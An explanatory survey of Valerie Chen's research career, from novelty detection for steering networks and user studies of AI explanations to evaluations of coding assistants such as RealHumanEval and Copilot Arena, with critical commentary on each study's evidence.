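# Valerie Chen's research career: from testing AI explanations to evaluating coding agents

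## Education and early research, 2019 to early 2021

Valerie Chen is a machine learning researcher who studies what happens when people use AI systems to do their work. In mid-2026 she was a final-year PhD student in Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning Department, advised by Ameet Talwalkar. Early in her doctorate she studied whether explanations of a model's predictions help the people who receive them, and she later studied much the same question for AI programming tools. Her work is interesting mostly for its method. A model can score well by itself and still be of little use to its user, but researchers usually measure only the score because measuring usefulness requires recruiting people and watching them work. Chen has run many such studies, nearly always with co-authors.

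Chen grew up in Northern Virginia and went to a technology-focused high school. An internship at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington first made her want to do computer science, according to Yale Scientific's *Undergraduate Profile* (2019). She took a BS in computer science at Yale, in the class of 2020, and worked there in the lab of Zhong Shao, who wanted a more secure operating system for self-driving cars. By late 2019 she was also working with a lab in Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute on tasks that a robot has to break into smaller ones. She co-authored research on that subject with Abhinav Gupta and Kenneth Marino of Carnegie Mellon. On her homepage, Chen lists a Rising Stars in Data Science award, a Carnegie Mellon Presidential Fellowship, a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship, a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop and oral presentations at the AAAI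 conference.

Two of her 2019 papers differ in topic from the rest. In *Secure Computation for Machine Learning With SPDZ*, Chen, Pastro and Raykova (2019) tested software that lets several parties compute on their combined data without revealing it to one another. In *Video-Text Compliance*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for checking whether a person in a video is following a written instruction. Chen was the eleventh of 13 authors on that paper, most of them at IBM.

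### Detecting roads a driving model has not seen

A steering network takes an image of the road and returns a steering angle. It does so even when the image is unlike anything in its training data, with no indication that the angle may be wrong. Chen suggested that Shao's group look for such cases. She told Yale Scientific that she wanted to "identify situations where the machine will make an incorrect, untrustworthy prediction".

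*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019), with Chen as first author, describes a two-stage detector. The first stage computes a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels that contributed most to the network's output. On a good road image, the map shows lane edges and leaves out clouds and shop signs. As a check, the team trained one network on real steering angles and another on random ones, and only the first produced maps that picked out the edge of the road.

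The second stage is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds the kind of image it was trained on well and other kinds poorly, so a bad reconstruction is a sign of novelty. Earlier work had fed raw camera images to the autoencoder and measured the quality of the reconstruction by mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixels. Chen and her co-authors fed it saliency maps instead and used the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no correspondence. They compared the measures on two copies of a road image, one with random noise added and one brightened. Mean squared error was almost the same for both (91.7 and 90.6), but structural similarity was 0.64 for the noisy copy and 0.98 for the brightened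 one.

For the main test, they trained on images from a public set of more than 45,000 that the online school Udacity had collected from real driving in Mountain View, California. The unfamiliar images came from a model car on the lab's indoor track. In tests on 500 held-out images from each source, the Udacity images scored about 0.7 on average and the indoor images scored close to zero. The detector flagged every indoor image as novel. It also separated noisy copies of the Udacity images from clean ones, though by a smaller margin, which mean squared error could not do.

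Chen, Yoon and Shao presented a follow-up, *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020. They acknowledged that different driving datasets, such as images of a California street and an indoor racetrack, are relatively easy to tell apart, and they tried to detect a harder case, images that look normal but make the network steer at the wrong angle. In their example, the network correctly steers at 0 degrees on a road. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can shift each pixel very slightly in the direction that increases the error. The altered image looks identical to a human eye, but the network steers at 26 degrees.

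The new detector replaces the autoencoder with a second network, which takes the saliency map and ten numbers from the last hidden layer of the steering network and learns to predict the error in the steering angle. That predicted error is the novelty score. The two networks train side by side, and at each step the detector is also trained on attacked copies of the current images. The detector matched earlier methods at distinguishing one driving dataset from another and did better on attacked images. Its scores rose with the size of the attack and with the true steering error, while autoencoder scores for attacked and ordinary images overlapped heavily.

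Two features of the experiments limit that result. First, the detector was trained on the same type of attack used in the test. The team's other test, on images brightened as strong sun would brighten them, is probably fairer. There too the detector's score rose with the steering error, and the autoencoders missed the change. Second, the autoencoders in the comparison used mean squared error, so the team did not compare the new detector with the 2019 version, which used structural similarity. That version might well have done no better on bright images, since its insensitivity to brightness had been presented as an advantage. The team did not guarantee that the detector would work for every kind of novel input. They had in mind a car that slows down, or hands control to a person, when the score passes a set limit.

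### *Ask Your Humans*

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an agent that begins by acting at random may never reach it and so learn nothing. *Ask Your Humans* (Chen, Gupta and Marino, 2020) tried to address this problem with instructions people had written in ordinary English. Chen was first author, and the paper appeared in 2021 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

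The agent lives in a five-by-five grid modelled on the game Minecraft. It can move in four directions, flip a switch, grab, mine and craft, and its goal is to make a named item. To get iron ore, it must fetch a pickaxe, sometimes open a door with a key, walk to the ore and mine it. This counts as one step because it yields one item. A diamond pickaxe takes five steps. The objects are in new places each game, and the agent has 100 moves. People needed about 40 for a five-step item. Of the roughly 50 items, the team collected human data for 14 and kept 35 for testing.

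The human data came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who were paid 65 cents for three or four minutes. A worker typed an instruction, carried it out on the board, and repeated this until the item was done. Some workers gave too little detail, and others gave too much, with instructions like "press left". To avoid influencing the workers' wording, the team showed them a recipe for stir-fried vegetables instead of sample instructions from the game. The team collected 5,601 games with 35,901 instructions, such as "Grab the pickaxe" and "Grab the key; this may be useful", and 166,714 pairs of a board position and the move a person made there.

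The model has two parts. A language generator looks at the board, the inventory and the goal and writes an instruction. A policy, the part that picks moves, then receives the board again together with the generator's internal representation of that instruction. Training went in two stages:

1. In imitation learning, the whole model learned to reproduce both the workers' words and their moves.
2. In reinforcement learning, the policy played new games and got a reward only for a finished item. The team froze the language generator at this point, because further training bent its sentences away from human English.

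Neither training stage was enough alone. An agent trained only by imitation did badly, even after a note in the appendix corrected a bug that had understated its results. The corrected success rates with language were about 40 percent on one-step items, 15 percent on two-step items and zero on five-step items. An agent trained only on the reward struggled through items of one or two steps and could not complete longer ones. An agent trained in both stages completed longer items as well, but language made little difference on the 14 training items. Two alternative versions did about as well there after replacing the language generator with a network that either reconstructed the current board or predicted the next one.

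The difference appeared on the 35 items for which the agent had received no demonstrations, instructions or rewards. Each agent played 100 games per item.

| Agent | Success on the 18 unseen two-step items | Success on all 35 unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and reward, with language | 98% | 69% |
| Imitation and reward, no language | 81% | 55% |
| Board reconstruction instead of language | 55% | 30% |
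| Reward only | 46% | 23% |
| Board prediction instead of language | 33% | 22% |

In the last column, every agent does poorly on the long items. Excluding two-step items, the language agent succeeds roughly 40 percent of the time, against a little under 30 percent for the agent without language, and its results range from 98 percent on some items to zero on others. Still, the comparison supports the main claim fairly well. The two agents with a substitute for language had the same extra components and training stages as the language agent, yet they generalised worse than the agent with no extra components. So the gain does not come simply from having a second layer. Chen and her co-authors attribute it to words that can be reused in new instructions. An agent that has learned instructions for cobblestone stairs and for an iron ingot already has most of what it needs for a cobblestone ingot.

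A further test withheld three of the 14 training items, then supplied demonstrations of them without any reward. With all the demonstrations (300 to 500 per item), the language agent made the three-step items 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the best rival. With only about 20 demonstrations, it made two-step items 87 percent of the time and three-step items 5 percent of the time.

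The paper also presents the agent as interpretable because it describes what it is doing as it acts. The generated instructions followed the recipes closely, even for unseen items, and when the agent failed, the generator tended to repeat a single instruction. But this evidence comes from the authors' own reading of sample instructions. They did not test whether someone watching the agent could use the instructions to predict its next move or spot a mistake early. The policy also sees the board as well as the instruction, so a sensible instruction does not prove that the instruction caused the move.

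### Scores, people and explanations

These papers all measured a model working alone. Much of machine learning does the same with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored by a program. HumanEval, a well-known benchmark for code, has 164 short Python problems. The model writes a function for each, and the score is the share that pass the tests. Chen's later work departs from this approach. The abstract of her January 2026 talk, in the University of Waterloo's *Designing AI Systems for the Future of Work* (2026), describes going "beyond static benchmarks toward interactive, in-the-wild evaluation".

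How much a benchmark leaves out depends on the tool. A coding assistant answers questions or suggests code, such as the next three lines, and the programmer decides whether to accept, change or ignore each suggestion. A coding agent edits files and runs code by itself over many steps. *SWE-chat* (2026), SALT-NLP's collection of real agent sessions, opens with a sample session in which the agent responds to one request for a research paper by reading a bibliography, editing the source file and running the typesetting program. By September 2026, the collection held about 230,000 requests and 2 million such actions, or nearly nine actions per request.

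Researchers test whether a tool helps its users by running a user study, an experiment that compares how people do a task under different conditions. For example, they might measure how long programmers take to fix a bug, with half using an assistant and half working without one.

The same design works for an explanation method, a technique that reports which parts of an input drove a model's prediction. One such method produced the saliency maps in Chen's driving papers, but those maps went to another network, so no person had to interpret them. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods meant for human readers. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 50 percent. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in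 that sum are the explanation. A large positive weight on debt means that, for applicants like this one, more debt raises the predicted risk.

SHAP divides the prediction itself among the inputs. Suppose the model's prediction is 10 percent on average, 20 percent given only the applicant's income, 30 percent given only the debt, and 50 percent given both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after debt, so SHAP assigns it the average, 15. Debt adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after income, so it gets 25. Together, the two amounts equal the 40-point difference between the average prediction and this applicant's.

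The arithmetic cannot show whether a loan officer who sees either list of weights makes better decisions than one who sees only the 50 percent, even though both lists look informative. Chen's first paper with Talwalkar, which the computer science bibliography dblp dates to 2021, was about connecting such methods to use cases, the concrete tasks they are supposed to help with.

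## Testing whether explanations help people, 2021 to 2023

Researchers built explanation methods to do well on technical measures, then recommended them for purposes as broad as debugging a model or building trust in it. Chen's first paper with Talwalkar, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), argued that the connection between those measures and purposes was mostly missing. Chen and Jeffrey Li were co-first authors, with Joon Sik Kim, Gregory Plumb and Talwalkar. Versions of the article also ran in the magazines *ACM Queue* (2021) and *Communications of the ACM* (2022).

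The technical measures mostly test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the model correctly. An explanation is useful only if somebody does a job better with it, and Chen and her co-authors complained that researchers often treated evidence of faithfulness as evidence of usefulness. They wanted explanation methods to be more like medical tests. An X-ray is good for finding a broken bone and a heart monitor for finding an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health as a whole. To find out what an explanation method is good for, they proposed three steps:

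1. Define the use case. "Debugging" is too vague. After some discussion with a data scientist, it might become "find out whether this image model detects tennis rackets by looking for a person nearby".
2. Choose the methods. The team should first check that a simpler tool, such as the model's own confidence, won't do. It should also decide exactly how to read each explanation. SHAP weights, for example, look like slopes but aren't. If SHAP credits debt with 25 points of an applicant's risk, it does not follow that more debt would raise the risk further.
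3. Evaluate the methods on the use case. Cheap checks of faithfulness come first, then a simulated version of the task, and finally a user study.

### SimEvals

The simulated version, only a sketch in 2021, became a general procedure called SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). Chen was first author, and Plumb and Talwalkar were again among the co-authors. User studies are expensive, so most compare only a few explanation methods, often the best-known ones. SimEvals are meant to screen a longer list of methods before a user study.

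Fraud detection, which Chen also worked on, makes a good example. An analyst at an online shop sees the details of an order, a fraud score from the shop's model, and perhaps an explanation of that score. To build a SimEval for this job, a researcher would:

1. Take past orders and convert everything the analyst would have seen into numbers. Each order also gets the correct answer, fraud or not fraud.
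2. Train a second model to predict that answer from those numbers. Each explanation method gets its own SimEval, and one more does without any explanation.
3. Test each SimEval on new orders and compare their accuracy.

If the SimEval with LIME weights clearly beats the one without, the weights help to detect fraud, and LIME is worth trying on analysts. If it doesn't, LIME is a poor candidate. The SimEval can detect whether the explanation makes the answer easier to learn from a limited number of examples. Chen and her co-authors call this a measure of predictive information, which is slightly loose in the fraud case. With a single fixed fraud model, the explanation is calculated from the order, so it can't contain anything about fraud that the order lacks.

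To test whether SimEvals identify the explanations that help people, the team used three tasks. In the first, people predicted a model's output, and the team took these results from a 2020 user study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. In the second, people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price and said whether making it longer would raise the price. In the third, they judged whether an income model had learned from faulty data, in which the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners. For each of the last two tasks, the team recruited 80 workers on Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it.

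| Task | Explanation | SimEval accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Furniture prices | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM (a model that adds up one curve per input) | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
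| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

The large gaps between SimEvals reappear between groups of people. The best method also changes with the task, as the 2021 article suggested it would. LIME was the only explanation that helped with furniture prices, where people with SHAP did no better than guessing. For finding the faulty data, though, SHAP was much better than LIME. The small gaps are not reliable. On furniture prices, the SimEval with SHAP scored slightly higher than the one without an explanation, but people did slightly worse with SHAP than without an explanation. The evidence from outside the team is the weakest, because the margins of error in Hase and Bansal's human results overlap.

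Chen and colleagues write that a SimEval does not imitate human judgement and that its accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy. It has no cognitive biases, never gets overloaded, and is unaffected by how the screen looks. In their pilot studies, by contrast, people struggled with the furniture task when each item had three or more measurements, so the final version had two. When the instructions explained in more detail what an importance score was, several people misread the definition as a strategy and stuck to it instead of learning from the feedback. The team shortened the definition to fix this problem, which no SimEval would have caught. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, likewise concluded that replacing human evaluation with SimEvals was not yet realistic.

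### Fraud analysts at Feedzai

The workflow's last step is a test with real users doing their real job. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues came close to this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a study with Feedzai, a Portuguese fraud-detection company. Chen was fourth of nine authors. A retailer's model scored each order from 0 to 1,000. The system generally approved orders below 500 and rejected those above 617, and analysts reviewed the rest. About 15 percent of the orders they reviewed were fraudulent.

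All three analysts available for this work took part. They reviewed 500 past orders in each of seven conditions and could approve each order, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst. They saw the order alone, the order with the model's score, or the order with the score and an explanation listing the six inputs with the largest weights. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, which credits each input with the changes in the score along the path through the trees. Two more conditions were placebos, one listing inputs at random and the other listing irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

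Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the team measured results in dollars. They valued a correctly approved $100 order at $400, including the customer's future purchases. Declining that order by mistake counted as an $80 loss, because many customers would pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a $300 loss. "Percent dollar regret" is the money lost to mistakes as a share of what the legitimate orders could have brought in, so lower is better.

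| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 9.5 | 79 | 77% |
| Order and score | 8.9 | 51 | 82% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 | 82% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 | 81% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 58 | 83% |
| With random inputs | 9.0 | 56 | 83% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7 | 62 | 81% |

None of the three explanation methods significantly improved regret or accuracy over the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and the placebos worked about as well as the real explanations. The analysts still felt better informed. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME, which had the highest regret.

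The score itself did help, mainly with speed. The times in the table include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order, and the score cut escalations from 5.9 to 2.2 percent of orders. The drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

With so few analysts, the study can't rule out a small benefit from explanations. The 90 percent interval for regret with the score alone runs from about 7 to 11 percent, so an improvement of one percentage point could easily go unnoticed. All the analysts worked first with the order alone, then with the score, and last with the explanations. Practice should have helped them most in the last condition, which makes it harder to dismiss the finding that they were slower with explanations. Practice also makes the score's advantage over the order alone less certain.

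An earlier experiment with the same analysts, reported in Jesus, Belém and colleagues' *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had a different result. The score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. That experiment used an artificial half-and-half mix of fraud and legitimate orders, did not let analysts escalate, and measured accuracy instead of money. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different result to these simplifications. They may be right, but they changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered.

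Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) also used the Feedzai data to test SimEvals more realistically. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, they trained SimEvals on 1,000 of the orders and tested them on 500. Regret was 7.1 percent with TreeInterpreter, 8.1 with TreeSHAP, 9.7 with the score alone and 10.3 with LIME. The margins of error overlapped, so the SimEvals, like the analysts, showed no clear benefit from any explanation.

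The team took this as initial evidence in favour of SimEvals, but the evidence is weak. Two noisy experiments that both find no difference will agree whether or not one can predict the other. The averages don't match well either, since the SimEvals did better with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, but the analysts did not. For individual orders, a SimEval predicted the analyst's decision about as well as the original fraud score did. So far, the furniture and faulty-data tasks are better evidence for SimEvals, because those tasks had real differences to detect.

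Martin and her co-authors also used SimEvals to test a screen that hides the order and shows only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2 percent instead of 7.1) but rose to 15.2 percent with LIME. They did not test the screen on analysts.

### Matching documents

Conference organisers who assign reviewers to papers often start from an affinity score, a model's estimate of how well a reviewer's past work fits the paper. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated what else would help organisers choose. Chen was second author, and the team included Nihar Shah, a peer review specialist at Carnegie Mellon. Recruiting organisers would have been difficult, so the team designed a substitute task for crowdworkers. Each question showed a short summary and three news articles with their affinity scores, and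 the participant had three minutes to pick the article the summary described.

Everyone answered four easy questions and 12 hard ones. On the easy questions, the article with the highest score was always correct. On the hard ones, the articles covered similar events, and the highest score was correct only a third of the time, no better than chance. The 271 participants were split at random into five groups. A control group saw only the scores, and the other groups also saw highlights in the articles:

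- SHAP marked the words that had raised or lowered the affinity score.
- BERTSum, a summarising model, marked three key sentences per article.
- Two highlighters that the team built for this task marked the sentences most similar to each sentence of the summary, with exact matches in a darker shade. One measured similarity by shared wording and the other by meaning.

On the hard questions, the control group got 46.6 percent right. SHAP lowered this to 35.2 percent and BERTSum to 36.7 percent. Both of the team's own highlighters raised the score significantly, and the one based on meaning raised it to 58.6 percent and cut the average time from 42 to 33 seconds. Most participants in every group with highlights said the highlights helped, even in the groups that scored lower than the control group.

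The team had registered its hypotheses in advance, and an effect of 11 or 12 points in either direction is large. But the design puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because SHAP explains the affinity score, and that score was no help on the hard questions. One question depended on whether an article about a volcano in Chile mentioned rising rivers, and SHAP did not visibly highlight that detail. The team's highlighters are designed to find such details, because they compare the article with the summary and don't use the score.

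So the result is good evidence that explaining a poor score can mislead people. It is weaker evidence about assigning reviewers, because the right reviewer doesn't need to have written anything that matches the paper sentence by sentence.

### Intuition and reliance

At Microsoft Research, Chen studied what people were thinking when explanations failed, which performance figures like these don't measure. She worked with Q. Vera Liao, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Gagan Bansal. Bansal had led a 2021 study in which explanations lowered people's performance when the model was wrong. Chen was first author of *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) and ran the study sessions herself over video.

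Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning. Half used details such as age, job and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. They first did 16 cases alone, then did the same cases again while thinking aloud, this time with an AI prediction and an explanation. For eight cases the explanation was feature-based, showing LIME weights as bars or coloured words. For the other eight it was example-based, showing the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

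Chen and her co-authors found three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI:

- Intuition about the outcome. One participant knew that some truck drivers are well paid and ignored a prediction that suggested otherwise.
- Intuition about features. Some participants thought that age should count for more than education, and so distrusted an explanation that said the opposite.
- Intuition about the AI's limits. Many participants became suspicious when they saw that the AI had been wrong about similar people.

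On the income task, participants got 61 percent right alone, 61 percent with feature-based explanations and 71 percent with example-based ones. On biographies, the figures were 60, 64 and 71 percent. The AI alone got 62.5 percent, because the team had deliberately included six of its mistakes in every 16 cases. When the AI was right, accuracy was higher with both kinds of explanation than without them. When it was wrong, accuracy fell with feature-based explanations but stayed about the same with example-based ones. Participants said the coloured words made them skim, and some who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer because they couldn't find anything wrong with the feature weights.

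Most of the advantage of examples seems to come from cases where the AI had been wrong about both examples shown, which warned participants that it might be wrong again. The study's breakdown of results includes 78 decisions in which participants had examples and the AI was wrong. In 23 of them, the AI had also been wrong about both examples, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times. When the AI was correct, it had never been wrong about both examples, so this warning never misled participants. An earlier study by Wang and Yin may have found no such benefit because it showed only examples that the AI had predicted correctly.

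Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory, and the sample is small. The advantage was only marginally significant on the income task (p = 0.07), though it was significant on biographies (p = 0.04). The warning sign would also be less useful with an AI that made fewer mistakes. A more basic problem is that nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The study can compare examples with LIME, but it can't show that either is better than the prediction alone, the comparison that mattered at Feedzai.

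Participants were again poor judges of what helped them. Eleven preferred feature-based explanations, and seven of those eleven had done better with examples.

### The 2023 essay

In April 2023, Chen and Talwalkar concluded in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that existing explainable AI methods "are not useful for decision-making," based on the Feedzai and document matching studies. They urged researchers to build tools for particular use cases and to find cheaper ways of testing them, such as SimEvals.

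The two studies don't support a claim that broad. The evidence better fits a narrower one, that popular methods which give weights to parts of the input often fail to improve decisions over the model's score alone, and can make them worse. Both studies tested methods of this type, namely LIME, TreeInterpreter and versions of SHAP. The Feedzai study found no improvement when three analysts reviewed only the orders that the model was unsure about. The document matching study found harm, but with crowdworkers, news articles and a score that was useless on the hard questions. The essay also cites similar negative findings from other groups, so the pattern extends beyond Chen's own work.

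Chen's other results also point to exceptions. People did better with LIME on furniture prices and with SHAP on faulty data, although those tasks involved understanding a model rather than using it to make a decision. At Microsoft Research, people made better decisions with example-based explanations, which are also an existing method, than with LIME.

Only one positive result supports the advice to build for one use case at a time. Chen and Talwalkar describe their highlighter as marking similar passages in a submitted paper and a reviewer's profile, but in the experiment it marked news articles. The same team had designed both the highlighter and the task. They said they planned to try it next in more realistic peer review settings.

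## The move to AI programming assistants, 2023 to mid-2025

The fraud and document matching studies compared averages across groups of people. Averages can hide large differences between individuals. For example, a radiologist who gains nothing from a model's prediction may still benefit from a senior colleague's opinion. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), Umang Bhatt, Chen and colleagues tried to work out which form of help to show each person on each case. Bhatt and Chen contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

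### Choosing help for each person

Their tool, Modiste, starts with no information about the person. It treats the choice of help as a contextual bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result of only the option it picked. Each round has three steps:

1. A new case arrives, and Modiste estimates how likely the person is to get it wrong with each form of help.
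2. It shows the form with the lowest estimate, after an adjustment that makes it try options it knows little about.
3. The person answers, and Modiste records whether the answer was right.

The version of Modiste that worked best estimates error rates from the most similar past cases. Suppose someone made one mistake on four similar maths questions answered alone, and three mistakes on four answered with a language model's answer on screen. The estimated error rates are 25 and 75 percent, so Modiste would probably hide the model's answer on the next similar question.

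The team tested Modiste on 80 online workers. Thirty of them named the animal in each of 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The team had corrupted some of the images so that the model was reliable on deer and cats, while the other people's answers were reliable on horses and frogs. Over the last ten images, workers made significantly fewer errors with the best version of Modiste than with any fixed form of help, and fewer than with a policy based on what had suited most people in a pilot study.

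The other 50 workers answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a 2022 OpenAI model. Modiste led to better results than working alone, but no better than always showing the model's answer, because most people benefited from seeing the answer on most questions. Modiste did learn to withhold the answer from some people who were strong at mathematics.

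Personalisation clearly helped only in the task that the team had designed to need it, and that result comes from five people per condition. Modiste also needs feedback right after each decision on whether the person was correct, which is easy to provide for quiz questions but much harder in most jobs.

### RealHumanEval

By 2024 programmers were using language models widely, but model developers still compared them mainly on static benchmarks such as HumanEval. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether models with better benchmark scores were more useful as coding assistants. Hussein Mozannar and Chen were co-first authors, and the team included Talwalkar and David Sontag of MIT.

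The study had 243 participants, about 80 percent of them computer science students. They worked in a web-based editor for 35 minutes on tasks from a set of 17. Three groups had autocomplete, which suggests code at the cursor, each with a different model: CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b or GPT-3.5. Four groups had a chat window with a chat version of one of those models or with GPT-4o. A control group had no AI. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, because at work an assistant has no access to what the programmer has in mind.

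Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average. The table combines the autocomplete and chat groups for each model.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

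GPT-4o, which the team tested only as a chat assistant, saved 60 seconds and was rated 6.9. Only GPT-3.5's time difference was statistically significant. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

Models with better benchmark scores tended to save more time, but not in proportion. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19 percent higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 23 percent faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85 percent higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8 percent faster. GPT-4o brought no significant further gain. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful in practice after a certain point.

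That is possible, but the study's groups of roughly 25 to 35 people were too small to establish it. The 95 percent interval for the 23 percent gain runs from 3 to 39 percent, and the interval for the 8 percent gain runs from 11 percent slower to 25 percent faster, so the two gains could easily be the same size. The GPT-4o group also took part later than the others, so its members were not randomly assigned.

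As in the explanation studies, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. CodeLlama-34b appeared to save participants about a minute per task, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions than of GPT-3.5's and rated it the least helpful of the three models in the table. They complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow. The replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as GPT-3.5's.

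Whether an accepted suggestion stays in the code may be a better signal than the acceptance rate. The team checked whether accepted suggestions were still there, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b lasted longer than those from CodeLlama-7b, a pattern that matches the time savings more closely than acceptance rates do.

The effect of AI help also depended on the type of task. It cut the time for data manipulation by 26 percent and for editing existing code by 17 percent, but made people 11 percent slower on algorithmic problems, which the team had taken from HumanEval. The team calls this evidence only suggestive, but it is another reason to doubt that a HumanEval score predicts how much time a programmer will save.

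### Help without a request

Chat users in that study complained that they had to explain their code and their problem to the assistant, and autocomplete users complained that constant suggestions broke their train of thought. In her next study, Chen looked for something in between, a proactive assistant that offers help before anyone asks. She was first author of the paper, which appeared in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

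In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for studying proactive help in programming: language models were already successful there, and the code files form a well-defined work context. An assistant inside the editor can read those files, so it has some basis for guessing what the programmer needs.

Their assistant used GPT-4o and put its suggestions in a chat panel. Each suggestion began as a one-line summary, such as a possible bug fix, which the programmer could expand, copy or delete. To decide what to suggest, the team had sorted 100 real questions from programmers to ChatGPT into eight types, including debugging, explaining code and writing tests. The timing followed simple rules:

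- While the programmer was typing, chatting or looking at an earlier suggestion, the assistant stayed silent.
- After five idle seconds it could make suggestions, but no sooner than 20 seconds after the last suggestion or chat.
- When the programmer ran code that produced an error, it offered help immediately.

Each of 65 students spent 20 minutes with one of three versions of this assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, in random order. The first version could preview a suggestion as highlighted changes in the code, and the other two could not. The third also cut the 20-second wait to five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and dropped some of the instructions that guided the model.

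| Version | Increase in test cases passed | Share who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Suggestions only | 18% | 90% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. On the tasks that involved building a small system, 33 percent of participants' programs included tests when the assistant was proactive, compared with 13 percent with ordinary chat.

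The frequent version was about as good for productivity as the one with preview, but fewer than half of its users preferred it. Users called it "distracting" and "annoying". In all three groups, some people complained about irrelevant suggestions or said they were more used to ordinary chat. One worried that relying on suggestions would keep them from understanding their own code. Many wanted to turn the suggestions off or choose how often they appeared.

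The comparison with ordinary chat has a serious weakness, though, because only the proactive assistant could see the participant's code. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from the extra context rather than from the assistant taking the initiative. One participant said the proactive assistant was better "because it had more context". Testing a chat assistant that read the code but waited for questions would have separated the two explanations.

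The comparison between versions is fairer, since all of them could read the code. It shows that a few design changes can make people dislike an assistant that still helps them. The team changed three things at once, so they can't say how much of the dislike was due to frequency alone.

### Copilot Arena

User studies like these take months, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. Chen and Wayne Chi, another Carnegie Mellon PhD student, wanted evidence from real programming that they could keep collecting as new models came out. They worked with the creators of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and were co-first authors of the resulting paper. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions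 from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

When the programmer pauses, the extension shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other, without naming the models. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing. The order is random, and the extension waits until both suggestions are ready so that a faster model gains no advantage from its speed.

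That rule means the slower model sets the delay, and people were less likely to accept anything after a long wait. The team used past data to estimate the delay for each of the 45 possible pairs of models, then picked fast pairs more often. An adjustable setting kept the slower pairs in use, because ranking all the models requires votes on each one. The median wait fell from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

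#### Filling in the middle

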